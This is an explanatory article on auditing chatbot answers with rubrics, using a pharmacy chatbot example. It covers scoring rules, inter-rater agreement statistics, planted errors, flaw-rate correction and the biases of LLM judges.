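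The pharmacists choose yes-or-no items with a severity rating, plus highlighting for false statements and invented sources. They add a free-text box for anything else.

### One answer, two verdicts

For the warfarin question, the pharmacists turn their general criteria into six specific items. They also give each item a weight so they can compare two rules for combining the item scores.

| Item | Severity if not met | Weight | Result | Points |
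|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose, interval and daily limit match the leaflet | Serious | 30 | Met | 30 |
| Warns about bleeding with warfarin | Serious | 20 | Not met | 0 |
| Gives signs of stomach bleeding that need urgent help | Serious | 20 | Met | 20 |
| Says not to add another anti-inflammatory painkiller | Moderate | 15 | Met | 15 |
| Says to see a doctor if pain lasts over ten days | Minor | 10 | Met | 10 |
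| Any source cited exists | Minor | 5 | Doesn't apply | – |
| Total for items that apply | | 95 | | 75 |

This answer fails if any serious flaw is enough to fail it. Under a weighted sum, it earns 75 of the 95 points available on the items that apply, or 79%, so it passes if the pass mark is 75%.

An answer can also pass the serious-flaw rule but fail the weighted sum. For example, an answer might warn about warfarin but leave out the advice on other painkillers and lasting pain, and cite a study that doesn't exist. It has no serious flaw, but it scores only 70%. The pharmacists' main flaw rate counts every answer with at least one flaw, so it includes both kinds of answer.

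Raising the weight of the warfarin item above 25 would make the first answer fail, but adding items to the rubric could let it pass again. If the pharmacists added five easy items worth five points each and the answer met them all, its score under the original weights would rise to 83% without making the customer any safer. The lowest level of the scale also affects the score. Bai and colleagues multiply each criterion's weight by its level, add the results and divide by the highest level. If the weights sum to 100 and the levels run from 1 to 5, a text at the lowest level on every criterion still scores 20 out of 100.

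The serious-flaw rule suits the pharmacists' concern better, but it lets a single false alarm fail a sound answer. If an auditor wrongly marks each of the three serious items 5% of the time, and these mistakes are independent, about 14% of sound answers will fail.

Neither rule fixes items that lack proper conditions. The best reply to this customer might be just two sentences, telling them not to take ibuprofen with warfarin unless their doctor advises it and to ask a pharmacist about other painkillers. That reply would earn 20 points out of 95 under the current table. The items about doses, other painkillers and the rest should apply only if the chatbot has suggested that the customer can take ibuprofen.

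### What a total concealed in Korean essays

*When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) analysed scores that three undergraduates majoring in Korean language and literature gave to six student essays and 24 essays by four language models. The rubric had 16 criteria worth 100 points in total. The total scores made the models look like better writers all round, with their essays averaging 71.79 points and the students' 53.44.

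Two formal criteria, spelling norms and a register suited to the genre, accounted for 8.19 points, or 44.7% of the gap. All 72 ratings of machine essays reached the maximum for spelling, and 70 reached it for register. The students had the highest average, or tied for it, on both creativity criteria and on natural Korean phrasing. The readers agreed only weakly on those three criteria, so the evidence that students were more creative is thin. Still, someone who saw only the totals wouldn't know that the students may have done better on these criteria.

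The rubric gave expression 50 of its 100 points, compared with 10 of 45 in the national framework that the readers had adapted. This weighting affected the scores, but Park and Han found that the models stayed ahead under other weightings too. A more awkward problem is that the readers had helped write the rubric after learning which essays in an earlier batch came from machines. They also guessed the source of each essay as they scored it, so their ideas about machine writing may have affected both the criteria and the marks. Six student essays are also far too few to support conclusions about students in general.

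### Where criteria come from

The pharmacists took their definition of a necessary warning from official leaflets. Such documents give auditors a source to cite in a dispute, but they were written for other purposes and don't cover problems such as an invented journal article. Experts and patients can propose criteria from experience. Language models can draft criteria with little effort, but *RubricArmor* (2026) illustrates two ways the drafts fail. One rubric lacks a criterion that would have caught a factual error, and another has a criterion so loosely worded that a wrong answer meets it. People who write rubrics can make both mistakes too.

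Auditors can also read a batch of answers, describe what is wrong with them and group the descriptions. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) did this in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*. Two scientists wrote 68 questions about their own papers on aircraft noise and on testing materials without damaging them. The team's system searched the papers for relevant sentences and passed them to Mixtral-8x7B, a fairly small open model, which wrote an answer. The scientists then commented on each answer.

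Each scientist then labelled the errors in their own set, and a language technology specialist, whom the study calls the model developer, labelled all 68 answers. Together they produced 49 distinct labels. Both the scientists and the developer used 20 of these, only the developer used 14, and only the scientists used 15. In three two-hour meetings, the whole team merged the labels into 20 error patterns in seven categories: incorrect answers, invented content, incomplete answers, misread questions, failures to combine sources, formatting problems and system failures.

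One answer shows what subject knowledge added. The question was how a team had tested an array of microphones before putting it into regular use. The model described one test but left out the main one, which came first and taught the team most of what it learned. Both the developer and the scientist noted that crucial information was missing, but only the scientist recognised an error in the sequence of tests. A yes-or-no rubric would not have recorded this difference, because both would have marked the answer as flawed.

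Ten more scientists from the same NASA research centre, with 10 to 45 years of research experience, then tried out the list, or schema, of error patterns. Each chose three of their own papers and wrote 12 questions about them. They first read the answers, voicing their reactions and pointing out whatever seemed wrong. Then they reviewed the answers again using 34 questions based on the schema.

In the first reading, all ten scientists noticed that the model had misinterpreted something in a paper, and eight noticed that it had missed a main point. Only one reported invented citation details, and that was by luck, because the model had got the scientist's own name wrong. With the schema, the number reporting such details rose to eight according to the study's table, though only five are named in its text. The schema helped much less with the kinds of error that the scientists had already spotted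 without it. Nobody in either reading reported that the model had confused the order of events, the kind of mistake in the microphone answer, but without an independent count of the errors, we can't know whether the model had made any such mistakes.

The schema probably deserves much of the credit for the extra citations, since it included a direct question about citations and hardly anyone had checked them before. But some of the gain may have come from a second look, because the schema was always used on the second reading and no comparison group read the answers twice without it. The study also didn't measure false alarms, and its sample of ten scientists from one centre was small and unusually experienced.

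They also found the 34 questions tiring. A list that long would require 6,800 judgments for the pharmacists' 200 answers, compared with 600 for their three criteria. The pharmacists could keep the short list but make "look up every citation" a required step.

### Rubrics written by physicians

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a much larger collection of expert-written criteria. It contains 5,000 health conversations, most of them written by models, and the model under test writes the next reply in each. The criteria came from 262 physicians in 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a total of 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. A model judge decides whether the reply meets each criterion.

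*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reused HealthBench rubrics to grade 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results. Of the criteria it used, 85% were specific to one conversation, and the rest came from a shared set of 34. About 30% described something a good answer should avoid. For the shared criteria, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) found in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* that physicians disagreed slightly more when the wording called for a value judgment.

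HealthBench uses a weighted sum in which each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). The judge adds up the points for every criterion a reply meets, including the negative ones, and divides by the total of the positive points. Any result below zero becomes zero. Suppose 40 positive points are available. A reply that earns 36 of them but loses 10 for dangerous advice scores 65%, while a thinner reply that earns 24 and gives no dangerous advice scores 60%. The dangerous reply ranks higher, as it could in the pharmacists' example.

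*GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench gives no transparent reason for weighting one criterion above another and doesn't formally link its criteria to medical evidence. *GAPS* proposes generating criteria from authoritative guidelines instead. That would make the medical content easier to defend, but someone would still have to decide how many points to deduct for a dangerous sentence relative to the points given for helpfulness.

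The overall average also depends on the mix of conversations. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) identified 332 HealthBench conversations about mental health. Postpartum depression accounted for 26.8% of them, suicidal crisis for 4.5% and psychosis for 0.9%, or about three conversations. A good HealthBench score is therefore almost no evidence of how well a model responds to someone with psychosis.

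Zheng and colleagues tried a different combining rule in their own benchmark, which has 2,500 Chinese medical cases with 30 yes-or-no criteria each. An answer that meets fewer than ten criteria gets no credit. If it meets *s* criteria and *s* is at least ten, its credit is

(*s* − 9) / 21.

Under this rule, an answer that meets 20 of the 30 criteria earns 52%, compared with 67% under a simple average. The rule lowered GPT-5.2's score from 52.1% to 32.9%. It also identified 2,608 answers from 11 models that met only eight or nine criteria, which a simple average would have scored at 27% to 30%. Four-fifths of what those answers lacked was medical content specific to the case.

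The threshold of ten came from physicians. Zheng and colleagues had physicians write answers to 285 cases, and a separate group scored these against the same criteria. On average, the answers met 10.19 of the 30. A doctor's brief answer may be adequate for a patient without covering everything a committee of doctors could list, so a low score on a long rubric doesn't prove that the advice is bad. A high score doesn't prove that it's safe either, because all 30 criteria count equally, and an answer that met 29 but didn't tell the patient to call an ambulance would get about 97%. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights don't reflect clinical severity.

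OpenAI has since released two more benchmarks of this type. HealthBench Professional covers questions from clinicians and has 525 tasks selected from 15,079 conversations. In 115 of the tasks, the clinician sends a second message that refines the question, but *MDIA* (2026) reports that OpenAI's public reference code passed only the last message to the model, leaving out context that the rubric assumed it had. Longer answers can also affect automated scores, and *InclusionMed* (2026) reports using the benchmark's length-adjusted version. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, OpenAI says that its GPT-5.4 outscored doctors who had unlimited time and internet access.

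The other is MentalHealthBench, which the company announced in September 2026 in *Introducing MentalHealthBench*. Two specialists independently wrote criteria for each of its 1,215 synthetic conversations, and a third reviewed them, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*. The developers also consulted 44 adults who had used AI for emotional support, but only about non-acute conversations. Diario TI cautions that the scores are not an independent clinical validation, because OpenAI designed the test, chose its own model as the judge and published the results.

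### Changing the criteria, then freezing them

However carefully the pharmacists write their rubric, the first few answers will probably include cases they didn't consider. One answer tells a customer to "read the leaflet for interactions", and the pharmacists haven't decided whether that counts as a warning. Another gives the right dose for a product that is sold only in another country. The pharmacists couldn't have listed every such case in advance.

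Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, named this problem criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading the outputs helps them work out what their criteria are. Some criteria also seem to depend on the outputs people have seen, which makes it hard to fix the whole rubric beforehand. Shankar and colleagues built a tool that generates possible automatic checks while people grade a sample of outputs, then selects the checks that match those grades.

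The same thing happened in the NASA study. Its ten additional scientists found invented mathematics, technical content and background knowledge, which the original list didn't cover, and Martin-Boyle and colleagues added all three. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) deliberately adds criteria during a model's training as new weaknesses appear. An audit can't keep adding criteria throughout. If the pharmacists become stricter at answer 120, their flaw rate will mix two standards, and a comparison between early and late answers will partly measure the change in standards.

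They can make most changes to the rubric during a pilot. Two pharmacists independently score about 30 answers to questions outside the final 200, compare their marks and rewrite any rule that caused trouble. A problem that affects one answer in ten has a 96% chance of appearing in a pilot of that size, but one that affects one answer in fifty has only a 45% chance, so the pharmacists also include some cases they expect to be difficult to score. They then try the revised rubric on a fresh batch. If they plan to compare two versions of the chatbot, they should include answers from both, or the rubric may work better for catching the old version's mistakes than the new one's.

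When a batch leads to no changes, the pharmacists freeze the rubric. They save a dated copy with a version number, along with the examples that settled difficult cases, and start on the 200 answers. If an auditor then finds a new kind of flaw, they describe it in the free-text box and don't add it to the main count. If the flaw is too dangerous to leave out, the pharmacists write a new version of the rubric, rescore every answer and report the rates under both versions.

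## Checking that the scorers agree and are right

Two pharmacists score the answers with the frozen rubric, without seeing each other's marks, and then count how often their verdicts match. Two people who pass nearly everything will match most of the time even if neither can recognise a flaw, so a high count doesn't show that the pharmacists can.

### Agreement beyond chance

In one set of 100 answers, both scorers pass the same 94 and flag the same one. The first scorer flags three that the second passes, and the second flags two that the first passes.

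| | Second scorer flags | Second scorer passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First scorer flags | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| First scorer passes | 2 | 94 | 96 |
| Total | 3 | 97 | 100 |

Their raw agreement is 95%. Statisticians usually adjust this figure for the agreement that luck alone would produce, using the form

(*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*),

where *A* is raw agreement and *E* is the agreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. The various measures differ in how they calculate *E*.

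Cohen's kappa is the best known. To find its *E*, imagine that each scorer flags answers at random, but as often as they did in reality. If the first scorer flags a share *f*₁ of the answers and the second a share *f*₂, the formula, as set out in *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, is

*E* = *f*₁*f*₂ + (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂).

The agreement expected by chance here is 0.04 × 0.03 + 0.96 × 0.97 = 0.9324, so kappa is (0.95 − 0.9324) / (1 − 0.9324), or about 0.26.

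Gwet's AC1 uses the average share of flags, *f*, which is 3.5% here. For two scorers and two possible verdicts, the general formula in *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of how doctors read scans of artificial joints, reduces to

*E* = 2*f*(1 − *f*).

This gives 0.0676, and AC1 is (0.95 − 0.0676) / (1 − 0.0676), or about 0.95.

The same verdicts have therefore produced scores of 0.26 and 0.95. On Landis and Koch's popular scale for kappa, 0.26 is "fair" agreement and anything above 0.81 is "almost perfect". Landis and Koch acknowledged that their cut-offs were arbitrary, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying the cut-offs to AC1.

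The gap arises because flags are rare. Two scorers who flagged 4% and 3% of answers at random would agree on 93% of them, so real scorers can beat chance by at most seven percentage points, and five disagreements use up most of that margin. If the scorers had each flagged about half of the answers and still disagreed on five, chance agreement would be about 50% and kappa would be 0.90. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* reports Gwet's objection that chance agreement should never exceed 50%. With two possible verdicts, chance agreement as AC1 calculates it never does.

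Kappa is often low even when raw agreement is high. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports that domain experts who checked a mostly correct set of labels agreed 92.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.067. Kappa is zero when one scorer gives every answer the same verdict and the other doesn't, which happened in parts of *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026). In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) treats such low kappas as artefacts of lopsided data and prefers AC1. In one case there, raw agreement was 99.8%, a version of kappa was 0.523, and AC1 was 0.996.

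That preference is risky in an audit, where the rare verdict is the one that matters. Suppose each scorer flags three answers in 100 and they never flag the same one. Raw agreement is 94% and AC1 is 0.94, but kappa is slightly below zero, which better reflects that they didn't agree on a single flaw. Kappa isn't always low when a verdict is rare. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), three experts judged whether models had refused a request, which happened in about 5% of cases. They agreed 97.3% of the time with a kappa of 0.72, because they mostly picked out the same refusals. On another question, where about 99% of cases had the same answer, they agreed 99.0% of the time but kappa was only 0.17.

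The pharmacists should publish the whole two-by-two table, because readers can calculate any of these measures from it. They should also report agreement on flags. The two scorers raised seven flags in total, and only two fell on the same answer, so agreement on flags is 2/7, or 29%. Agreement on passes, calculated the same way, is 97%. Only six answers drew any flag, so neither coefficient is much evidence of how the scorers would handle the next flawed answer.

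### Wrong together

Two scorers who tend to miss the same flaws will agree more often, but together they will catch fewer flaws. Suppose 40 answers are flawed and each scorer catches 24 of them. If their misses are unrelated, they will both miss about six. But if they trained under the same supervisor and learned the same outdated advice, they may miss the same 16, and they would then agree on every flawed answer.

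In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested whether making scorers agree improves a rubric. Their scorers were five model judges from three companies. For each rubric, they found the clauses on which the judges disagreed most and had Claude Opus 5.5, one of the five judges, rewrite them. As a control, they had it rewrite an equal number of other clauses, chosen at random, in the same way. They then compared the judges' scores with existing human ratings of news summaries, medical conversations and chat.

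On the summaries, rewriting the rubric's disputed clauses raised agreement among the judges by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, while the control edits made little difference. Agreement with the expert raters changed by −0.007, with an interval from −0.037 to 0.021, so the judges apparently converged on a reading of the rubric that differed from the experts'. On the other two sets of material, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the thresholds Han and Kim set in advance.

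Human scorers might respond differently to clearer wording, and the experts' ratings are imperfect. Still, the pharmacists could make the same mistake during their pilot. If they rewrite a rule until everyone applies it the same way, they should then check the new rule against the medicine's leaflet.

### Planted errors

To check whether scorers are right, the pharmacists need some answers they already know to be sound or flawed. A pharmacist who will not be scoring can create a flawed answer by inserting an error into a sound one, then mix it in with the real answers.

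Each planted flaw must be about as hard to spot as the chatbot's own. Han and Kim gave every judge 30 made-up items before their experiment, half clearly good and half clearly bad. This is a sensible way to catch a broken judge, but a scorer could pass and still overlook a subtle omission. The pharmacists therefore imitate flaws that the chatbot produced in the pilot. They change "once a week" to "once a day" in an answer about methotrexate, delete the sentence about warfarin and edit the surrounding text to hide the gap, or give a real article the wrong journal and year. Each altered answer gets one flaw and keeps its length and tone. A second pharmacist confirms that the original was sound and that the new version breaks a criterion.

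Even when the pharmacists imitate carefully, they can copy only the flaws that somebody noticed in the pilot, so the planted flaws will not include any that everyone overlooks. The detection rate measured on them is therefore probably too high.

Scorers must not be able to recognise the planted answers by anything except their errors. The planted answers should have the same layout as the rest and appear at random positions, and no scorer should see both versions of one answer. It also helps to make harmless edits to some sound answers, so that awkward wording alone doesn't reveal a planted error. Scorers can know that some errors are planted, as long as they don't know how many. Too many planted errors could change how they score. If 10 of 200 real answers are flawed and the pharmacists add 40 answers with planted errors, the share of flawed answers rises from 5% to 21%, and scorers may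 become more suspicious than usual. The pharmacists can avoid this by spreading the planted errors over several audits. Either way, they leave the planted answers out when they calculate the chatbot's flaw rate.

If the first scorer catches 24 of the 40, the estimated detection rate is 60%, with a Wilson interval from 45% to 74%. The false-alarm rate has to be measured on sound answers, which the pharmacists must check more thoroughly than an ordinary scorer would. If the scorer wrongly flags 7 of 50, that rate is 14%, with an interval from 7% to 26%. Splitting the results by criterion is also useful, because someone who catches nearly every wrong dose but few missing warnings needs different training from someone with the opposite pattern. With about ten planted errors of each kind, though, only large differences will be visible.

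### Practice, double scoring and adjudication

Scorers need practice before their scores count. In a calibration round, each person scores the same 20 or so practice answers alone, compares the results with reference labels and discusses the differences. These rounds test the scorers, whereas the pilot tested the rubric. The pharmacists should stop when their error rates on fresh practice answers level off. If they stop as soon as everyone agrees, a confident senior colleague may have talked the others into a wrong rule.

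Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Same Ranking, Different Winner*, ran a similar check before having models judge whether 1,902 stored memories from conversations supported the answers to questions. One person and four models first labelled 115 of the cases. Agreement among all five was high, with a kappa of 0.83 on whether a memory was relevant. But several pairs of models agreed more with each other (0.89 to 0.91) than any model did with the person (0.77 to 0.87). With only one human labeller, nobody can tell whether the models shared a mistake or the person made one.

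During the audit, two people score each answer without seeing each other's verdicts. If that takes too long, they can both score a random 50 of the 200 answers and still learn how much the verdicts depend on who is scoring. They calculate agreement before discussing their verdicts, as the two annotators in *Move Fast and Mend Things* did, because agreement will be 100% after a discussion that settles every difference.

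A third person, the adjudicator, then settles the disagreements. The adjudicator sees the answer, the rubric and the evidence each scorer copied out, but not the scorers' names, so that a senior pharmacist's verdict doesn't win because of rank. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends blind double review, adjudication for difficult cases, and reporting how often the reviewers overturn a verdict. If the adjudicator keeps siding against one scorer on missing warnings, that scorer's other verdicts on warnings are worth rechecking.

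Adjudicating only the disagreements misses any flaw that both scorers overlooked. In the example, the adjudicator would read five answers and skip the 94 that both scorers passed. The adjudicator should read some of those too, mixed in with the disputed ones so that they don't stand out. Finding no flaws in thirty of the 94 would be encouraging, but would still be compatible with as many as seven flawed answers among the other 64.

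### Tired scorers

Scorers' judgments change as they work through a long set of answers. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) had people judge whether news items were written by a machine and whether they were fake. They report that accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 items and declined after about 30, when participants increasingly called items fake. In *Eroding the Truth-Default* (2026), the same team says that fatigue affects judgments about truth, while judgments about the source stay fairly steady.

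The figure of 30 items is not a sound basis for a schedule. The median participant rated 12 items, so few people can have reached 30, and those who did may have been unusual. About 98% of the texts were machine-written. The published totals also conflict, because 1,054 people rating at least five items each would have produced more than 5,000 judgments, but the study reports 2,318. Checking a dose against a leaflet is also a different task from sensing that a news story is fake.

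The precautions take little effort anyway. The pharmacists can work in short sessions and give each scorer the answers in a different random order, so that the same answers don't always come last. They can also spread the planted errors and the verified sound answers evenly through each scorer's set, to check whether scorers catch fewer errors or raise more false alarms in the second half. With 20 planted errors in each half, though, a drop from 14 catches to 10 could easily be luck.

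### Correcting the flaw rate

Once the pharmacists have estimated a scorer's error rates, they can correct the flaw rate that the scorer reports. As the true rate *b* rises from 0 to 1, the observed rate *p* rises in a straight line from the false-alarm rate *F* to the detection rate *D*, which gives the Rogan–Gladen formula from the first section:

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

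The correction can be large. Suppose 5% of answers are flawed and the scorer has the rates just estimated, catching 60% of flawed answers and wrongly flagging 14% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the scorer catches 30 of the 50 flawed ones and wrongly flags 133 of the 950 sound ones. The measured flaw rate is then 16.3%, more than three times the true rate, and only 30 of the 163 flags are right. The formula recovers the true rate, since (0.163 − 0.14) / (0.60 − 0.14) = 0.05.

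It works that neatly only when the error rates are exact. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the uncertainty, which in the terms used here is

variance = [ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *b*)² *F*(1 − *F*)/*m*ₛ + *b*² *D*(1 − *D*)/*m*_f ] / (*D* − *F*)²,

where *n* is the number of audited answers, *m*ₛ the number of known sound answers and *m*_f the number of known flawed ones. With 200 audited answers, 50 sound ones and 40 planted errors, the corrected rate of 5% has a margin of about 23 percentage points either way. The truth could be anywhere from zero to 28%.

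About three-quarters of that variance comes from the false-alarm rate. When flaws are rare, *b*² is tiny and (1 − *b*)² is close to 1, so an error in *F* matters far more than an error in *D*. In this example the most efficient split would be about 13 verified sound answers for every planted error. Lee and colleagues suggest first testing a scorer on around ten items of each kind, then using the results to choose the split. Planted errors are still needed to learn what a scorer misses, but adding more of them would barely make this estimate more precise.

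The pharmacists would do better to remove the false alarms. The scorer would flag about 33 of the 200 answers, and a second pharmacist could reread those in an afternoon. If they removed every false alarm and kept every real flaw, the observed rate would fall to 3%. Dividing by 0.60 would again give 5%, now with a margin of about four percentage points. The second pharmacist would make some mistakes, but rereading would still improve precision more than adding hundreds of test answers.

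The formula is unreliable when the detection and false-alarm rates are close. With rates of 25% and 20%, a one-point error in the observed rate moves the corrected rate by 20 points. The formula also gives a negative result if the observed rate is below the false-alarm rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a model to decide whether pairs of reviewers' comments were similar, sets such results to zero. The model had recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. Its false-alarm rate was therefore 3.2%, and any observed rate below that became zero. Such a zero means that the flags are too few to distinguish from false alarms, and the true rate may be higher.

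The correction can also mislead auditors who compare two chatbots, and this problem is harder to notice. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of flawed answers differs between the known answers and the audited ones, which is why auditors can use planted errors. But it requires the scorer's error rates to depend only on whether an answer is flawed. Suppose 20% of answers are flawed in both the old and the new version of the pharmacy chatbot, and the scorer's false-alarm rate is 5% for both. The scorer catches 80% of the old version's flaws but only 50% of the new version's, because the new version writes more smoothly. It therefore flags 20% of the old version's answers and 14% of the new version's. Correcting both with the old version's error rates gives 20% and 12%, which makes an improvement that didn't happen look larger.

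Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this with real judges. One judge, Mistral Large, marked two small models' answers to biology questions. The gap between its chances of accepting a right answer and a wrong one was 0.38 for one model and only 0.09 for the other. In the worst case Fiedler found, using one set of error rates for two models made the more accurate one look worse, with an interval that excluded the true value. The pharmacists should estimate the scorers' error rates separately for each version they compare.

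### Model judges as scorers

A model judge can score thousands of answers overnight, but its scoring shows consistent tendencies, as human scoring does. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured several of these tendencies in August 2026 with methods that examiners have long used on human scorers. Twelve models from four companies scored 2,377 student essays, 977 in Portuguese and 1,400 in English, at least three times each.

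The largest effect was severity, a judge's tendency to mark high or low overall. On the Portuguese essays, scored out of 1,000, the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the most severe averaged 189 below, a spread of 219 points. On the English essays, the spread between judges was 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%. The human scores for the Portuguese essays came from practice websites and may not be a good standard, but better scores would shift every judge's average difference by the same amount, leaving the spread unchanged.

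Correlation, the usual check, would have missed all of this. Every judge's scores correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, because correlation measures whether two scorers rank essays similarly, not whether one marks everything lower. Severity matters as soon as there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, essays that the humans passed and Amazon's Nova Lite failed made up 56% of the whole set. Sunkavalli then used 100 human-scored essays to estimate the model's average offset from the human scores, and subtracted it. That share fell to 10%, but the model now passed 16% of the set that the humans had failed, so about a quarter of its verdicts were still wrong.

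Some judges are too lenient and miss flaws in an audit, while others are too severe and raise false alarms, so the pharmacists have to measure which kind they have. The judges in *CalibratedRubric* (2026) gave positive verdicts 56% to 63% of the time, while the human labels were positive 47% of the time. *BLUEX v2* (2026) also found its judge slightly lenient when marking answers to Brazilian university entrance exams.

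Halo is the tendency to let an overall impression influence the marks for separate criteria. An answer that opens with a correct dose might get credit for warnings it doesn't give. Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested that judges were more prone to halo than trained people, but it compared scores from different exams. When judges and humans scored the same essays on the same traits, no judge showed more halo than the more susceptible of the two human raters. Sunkavalli considers the question open. Scoring each criterion in a separate request roughly halved the effect among the cheaper judges, so the pharmacists could ask about doses, warnings and sources separately.

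#### Runs and versions

A judge usually gives the same verdict when it scores the same item again. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that one model gave the same verdict in all five runs on 99.2% of 510 rubric items. Different judges given the same rubric agree much less often. *Autorubric* (2026) compared two judges on 2,793 verdicts and found 78.5% agreement and a kappa of 0.53. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three models with identical prompts had an average kappa of 0.118.

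A model may give the same verdict each time but for different reasons. Shergadwala had four models write performance reviews and career statements for invented employees, then had each model judge all 320 texts 90 times. The verdicts were more than 99% stable. But when the judges explained whether a performance review stayed within its word limit, their most common explanation accounted for only 19% of runs on average. A judge might count 185 words in one run and 192 in the next, and pass the text both times. Shergadwala recommends using ordinary software for such checks, which can count words reliably.

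The study used older models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a strict measure of stability. A judge counted as inconsistent if it supported the same verdict with a different but equally good example. The study also didn't test whether the verdicts were correct. Still, it gives the pharmacists a reason not to accept a judge's explanation as evidence. If a judge marks a warning as missing and quotes a sentence from the leaflet, software can at least check that the sentence exists.

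Averaging a judge's scores over several runs doesn't solve the problem either, because the average is just as harsh or lenient as a single run. Sunkavalli found that one or two runs were enough for reproducible scores, but on three of the four English essay sets even the best judge was less accurate than a second trained person.

Updating a judge can change its scores more than randomness does. All five of Sunkavalli's comparisons between an older and a newer model from the same company showed a shift in severity. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did, and Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite did. If the pharmacists audited their chatbot in March and again in September, they could mistake an update to the judge for a change in the chatbot. Comparing both versions of a judge on the same 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts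 most of the time. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, took about 100 essays.

#### Literal reading and shared mistakes

A judge may apply the words of a criterion too literally. Suppose the criterion is "warns about bleeding with warfarin" and the chatbot writes, "Don't take ibuprofen while you're on your blood thinner, as it could cause a haemorrhage." A pharmacist would accept this, but a literal judge might fail it for not naming warfarin. A judge looking for the right words could also make the more dangerous error of passing an answer that mentions warfarin and bleeding only to say that there is nothing to worry about.

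*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares three language models with Jev, a classifier that picks from a list of permitted verdicts without writing any text, across 5,003 judgments from seven benchmarks. On six of seven groups of graded criteria, all four judges scored texts lower on average than people had. The gap was widest for essays by English learners, where people had put 36% of their marks in the top two levels and none of the four judges put more than about 4% there. The paper considers literal reading as one explanation, and Jev's developer warns that it may take negation and the scope of an instruction literally. The human raters may also have followed conventions that the written criteria left out, such as overlooking small grammatical slips. Or the judges may have been reluctant to give top marks, or have picked up the same habits in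 training. The data can't separate these explanations.

The second finding is that judges often make the same mistakes, which matters more for anyone relying on one judge to catch another's errors. Rao and Callison-Burch took the 84 wrong verdicts on graded criteria in which Jev was most confident and compared them with three language models' verdicts on the same items. The language models repeated Jev's mistake in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96%. If the errors had been unrelated, about 50% would have matched. The pattern was weaker for a second classifier, Perplexity's Decider, at 87% against an expected 48%. Letting several judges vote did not reliably beat the best single judge.

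Some of those mistakes may not be real. Among items rated by several people, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on items the raters disagreed on, so the judges may have both sided with a reasonable minority. Still, agreement between two model judges is weak evidence that either is right, even when they come from different companies and work in different ways.

### Before a judge replaces a person

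The pharmacists should start with a few hundred answers from the chatbot they are auditing, carefully labelled by people, because a judge's success on other material is a poor guide to how it will do on theirs. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies in which judges agreed with experts between 66% and 96% of the time. In one case it describes, agreement between Claude Opus 4.6 and human annotators on medical concepts fell from a kappa of 0.78 to 0.24 when the researchers altered the concepts. A judge that does well on ordinary answers may therefore miss planted errors, so the pharmacists need to test it on both.

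They should calculate detection and false-alarm rates for each criterion. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three judges checked replies to people showing signs of psychosis against seven criteria. Agreement with the clinical consensus ranged from a kappa of 0.34 to 1.00, depending on the judge and the criterion. The pharmacists might find that a judge can take over the dose checks but not the checks for missing warnings.

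If the judge gives scores, an audit should report both their correlation with the human scores and the average difference between the two. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German, reports both. It also tests whether the judge and humans agree on which answers pass, because a judge can rank exam answers well and still put the pass mark in the wrong place.

Agreement between humans is the standard for judging a model's agreement with them. The two human reviewers in *BLUEX v2* had a kappa of 0.82 with each other, and the judge had 0.69 with one and 0.64 with the other. A more direct method, the alternative annotator test, leaves out one human at a time and checks whether the model matches the remaining humans at least as well as the missing person did. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to 631 German students' responses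 in economics and medicine. The best model and prompt passed on 90 of 103 criteria, but they were picked from 523 set-ups. Picking the best of so many makes it look better than it is, so it would need to be tested again on fresh responses. Matching the humans is also weak evidence of accuracy if the humans catch only 60% of flaws, which is another reason to include planted errors.

Finally, the pharmacists run the judge twice on the same answers, reword a few criteria without changing their meaning, and count how many verdicts change. They record the judge's exact version and have it rescore the same 100 or so labelled answers before each audit. If those scores change, they re-estimate its error rates before using it on anything new.

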